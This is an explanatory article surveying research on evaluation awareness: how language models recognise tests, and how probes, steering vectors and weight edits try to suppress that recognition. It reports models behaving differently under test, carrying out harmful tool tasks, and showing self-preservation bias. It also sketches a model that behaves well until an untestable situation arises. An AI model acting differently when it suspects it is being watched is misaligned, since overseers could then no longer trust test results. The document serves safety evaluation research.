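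These experiments are weak evidence about the size of the effect. The researchers scored each failure with one fixed prompt and had the model always choose its most likely next token, so the same model always gives the same answer and its failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. Any change will therefore look abrupt. The fixed-strength runs lasted just 80 training steps, and the training data for the first failure was two short texts repeated 60 times each. A failure that returns under these conditions might reflect unstable training rather than a hidden encoding. The listed training examples for the third failure contain only harmless replies, so it is unclear how the model learned the secret.

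The user's profile, the year and the debugging mode were stand-ins for "test or ordinary use", and each appeared plainly in the prompt. The results show that a penalty can undo a connection between an obvious cue and a behaviour, but not that it can stop a model from working out that it is being tested. The researchers argue that the method should also work against triggers the developer does not know about, but in these experiments they trained the probe with labels for the cue that triggered the failure.

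The probe's position weakens the guarantee further. The last layer's output at one token directly determines only the next token. The model produces later tokens using attention, which draws on earlier layers' representations of the whole prompt. Information about the year can reach the answer this way without passing through the point the probe monitors, so even removing it completely at that point would not limit how much the full answer depends on the year.

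### Steering a trained model

Testers can also intervene on a trained model while it runs by adding a steering vector to its activations, the internal numbers that make up its representations. A common way to build the vector is to take the average activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies six open models, scales the vector to the typical size of the activations in its layer, then adds α times the result. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the prompt as a test, and a negative α does the opposite.

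Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this on a model whose behaviour in use they knew, because they had trained it themselves. The behaviour was harmless and easy to count: whether the model's Python code included type hints, optional notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. They prepared the model in two steps:

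1. They trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints in tests but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test.
2. They repeatedly let it write code in test settings and trained it on outputs that contained type hints.

The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. When the researchers used a steering vector to suppress evaluation awareness, the model behaved in tests as it did in deployment.

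The researchers built the vector from the original model, before either step, so they could not have fitted it to the type-hint behaviour. This makes the result more relevant to real testing, where the tester does not know what a model might be hiding. The model learned about its own test behaviour from documents, which is closer to how a real model might acquire such behaviour than training on a single cue. Still, the researchers chose the behaviour and deliberately connected it to testing.

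In models without such training, suppressing awareness can have opposite effects. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one request named plausible websites and organisations and the other named obviously invented ones. Another language model marked the passages of reasoning where the model being studied considered whether it was being tested. A linear probe distinguished the activations for these passages from those for passages about the task itself with 93% to 95% accuracy.

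Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the models' weights. They found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. When they subtracted it, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned a possible test fell from 17.7% to 0.8% for QwQ-32B, from 22.9% to 6.2% for Qwen3-32B, and from 11.7% to 0.9% for a version of Qwen trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

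To see how this affected safety, they gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a document from a university, and counted how often it used the provided tool to carry them out. The table shows the results for tasks that named real organisations.

| Model | Unchanged | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
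| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Suppression made QwQ safer and Qwen3 much less safe. The fall for the third model is only about four tasks out of 150, so it may be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that a model that suspects a test may either conclude that nobody will get hurt and carry out the task, or conclude that someone is checking whether it refuses, and refuse. All three unchanged models carried out tasks with invented organisations more often than tasks with real ones. QwQ carried out 69.7% of the tasks with invented organisations and 36.2% of those with real ones, which suggests that it was less careful when a request seemed to have no consequences. Hua and colleagues had trained their model to respond to tests in one particular way, so suppressing its awareness of being tested had one predictable effect.

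The second conclusion does not fully explain Qwen3's behaviour. If awareness of a test made it refuse, increasing that awareness should have made it refuse more often, but its rate of harmful actions rose slightly. The edits may also have damaged its tendency to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem used edits up to five times stronger for suppressing awareness than for increasing it. Random edits of the same size would help show how much of the change came from awareness.

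Other experiments also suggest that steering vectors change more than evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with directions associated with flattery and with scheming, and both increased its evaluation awareness by similar amounts. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of building a steering vector for the open model Kimi-K2.5. A vector built from the contrast between fiction and reality changed both the model's awareness and its harmfulness. Another vector reduced harm at every strength, whether it raised or lowered awareness, so the change in awareness cannot be the whole reason for the reduction.

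The same work separated recognising a test from choosing how to act in one. When the researchers steered a specially trained model towards recognition, it behaved more as it did in tests, but its mentions of testing did not increase to match. So a model that stops writing about tests, as QwQ nearly did, may still be responding to them.

Sometimes a model shows little awareness of being tested, so there is little to suppress. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B both towards and away from this awareness. Before steering, words that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's answers. Suppressing awareness left a measure of self-preservation almost unchanged, whereas inducing it raised the share of answers with such words to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation measure from 56.7% to 39.9%. Awareness probably didn't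 distort the original test result much, but a version of the model that recognised the test more often might have looked safer than it was.

Telling a model that it is not being tested can work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt seems to be a test. Stating in the model's instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset, a larger effect than any steering vector had. Stating that the model was deployed had a much smaller effect, possibly because developers can also test a deployed model. The distinction between a test and ordinary use is not always clean, so an experimenter has to define it before measuring information about it.

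Falsely telling a model that it is not being evaluated may stop working once models learn about the practice. If developers say "this is not an evaluation" only during evaluations, a model can infer from the statement that it is being evaluated.

### Why more capable systems may be harder to keep unaware

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the cue and could keep everything else the same. But realistic tests differ from ordinary use in their content. A safety test often gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, which few ordinary requests do. The model has to represent its task, and the task itself may show that it is a test. Hiding R completely would then mean hiding part of the task, just as hiding an applicant's sex completely would mean hiding whether they have a nursing licence.

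Adding realistic details may do little to hide a test. Of the prompts that made QwQ consider whether it was being tested, 43% were the versions with plausible names. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. If so, removing the multiple-choice layout or other visible signs of a test will do less to hide the test from a larger model.

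Weak cues also add up over a long task. Suppose a minor oddity, such as an unnatural file name, appears in 55% of the steps of a test and 45% of those of an ordinary task. After one step, a model that relies on this cue will guess correctly 55% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will be right about 84% of the time after 100 steps and 98% after 400. A probe that examined each step separately would find little information in any of them. Regime-blind fine-tuning used prompts of a sentence or two, so its experiments do not show whether a penalty can prevent this accumulation.

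Operators also have good reasons to tell a model about its situation. The forum post *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* points out that a coding assistant works better with a project's files and history, and argues that the incentive in most real uses is to supply as much context as possible. According to the post, developers will be able to limit awareness mainly in tests, by leaving out context, giving false information or changing activations. But if real users supply rich context and testers do not, the missing context becomes another cue that the model is being tested. A model also needs some knowledge of its situation to act safely, such as whether a command will affect a live system.

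### Making tests harder to recognise

The argument for regime-blind fine-tuning is that models learn simple signals more easily than complicated ones. If a penalty removes the simple signals, a model needs a more complex encoding to treat tests differently, and that encoding competes with the task for the model's capacity. The argument allows that a model may still recognise tests. It is plausible for behaviour that arises during training, although the failures that returned under stronger pressure suggest that models can sometimes learn another encoding.

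Hiding tests imperfectly can still make them more informative. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in ordinary use. If it mistakes 1% of tests for ordinary use, 100 independent tests have a 63% chance of exposing it. If it mistakes 5%, the chance is over 99%. For the tests to be independent, they must differ enough that a single cue does not reveal them all.

A more cautious model might behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. It would pass the tests, but it would also behave well in any ordinary situation that it could not distinguish from a test. The remaining danger is that it waits for a situation no tester could imitate, such as control of a large system that it has observed working for years, and hiding the tests better does not prevent this.

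Testers can also reduce the differences between tests and deployment by taking their tasks from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that if both contain the same tasks, those tasks will make a model suspect a test equally often in each. Test results would then remain a reasonable guide to how even a suspicious model behaves in deployment, as long as nothing else in the environment revealed the test. Real tasks are easier to use for testing everyday coding than for testing rare emergencies, which testers often most want to know about.

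Testers can limit steering to tests, so the deployed model keeps all its context and stays useful. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers may not have. Since suppression made Qwen3 less safe and QwQ safer, testers should compare the model's behaviour with and without steering instead of treating the steered result as its true behaviour. A large difference in either direction is a reason to distrust the ordinary test.

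The developers of regime-blind fine-tuning also propose that safety reports state how accurately a probe can distinguish tests from ordinary use at the points where a model makes its decisions. They would treat the figure as one piece of evidence, not as a condition for release. If accuracy is high, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Accuracy near 50% would be less informative, because a probe can miss a difference and a small sample cannot rule out a small leak. Even with the best possible probe, an auditor would need about 40,000 labelled examples to tell 50.5% accuracy from guessing, and at 50.5% the rate of a behaviour could still differ by one percentage point between tests and ordinary use.
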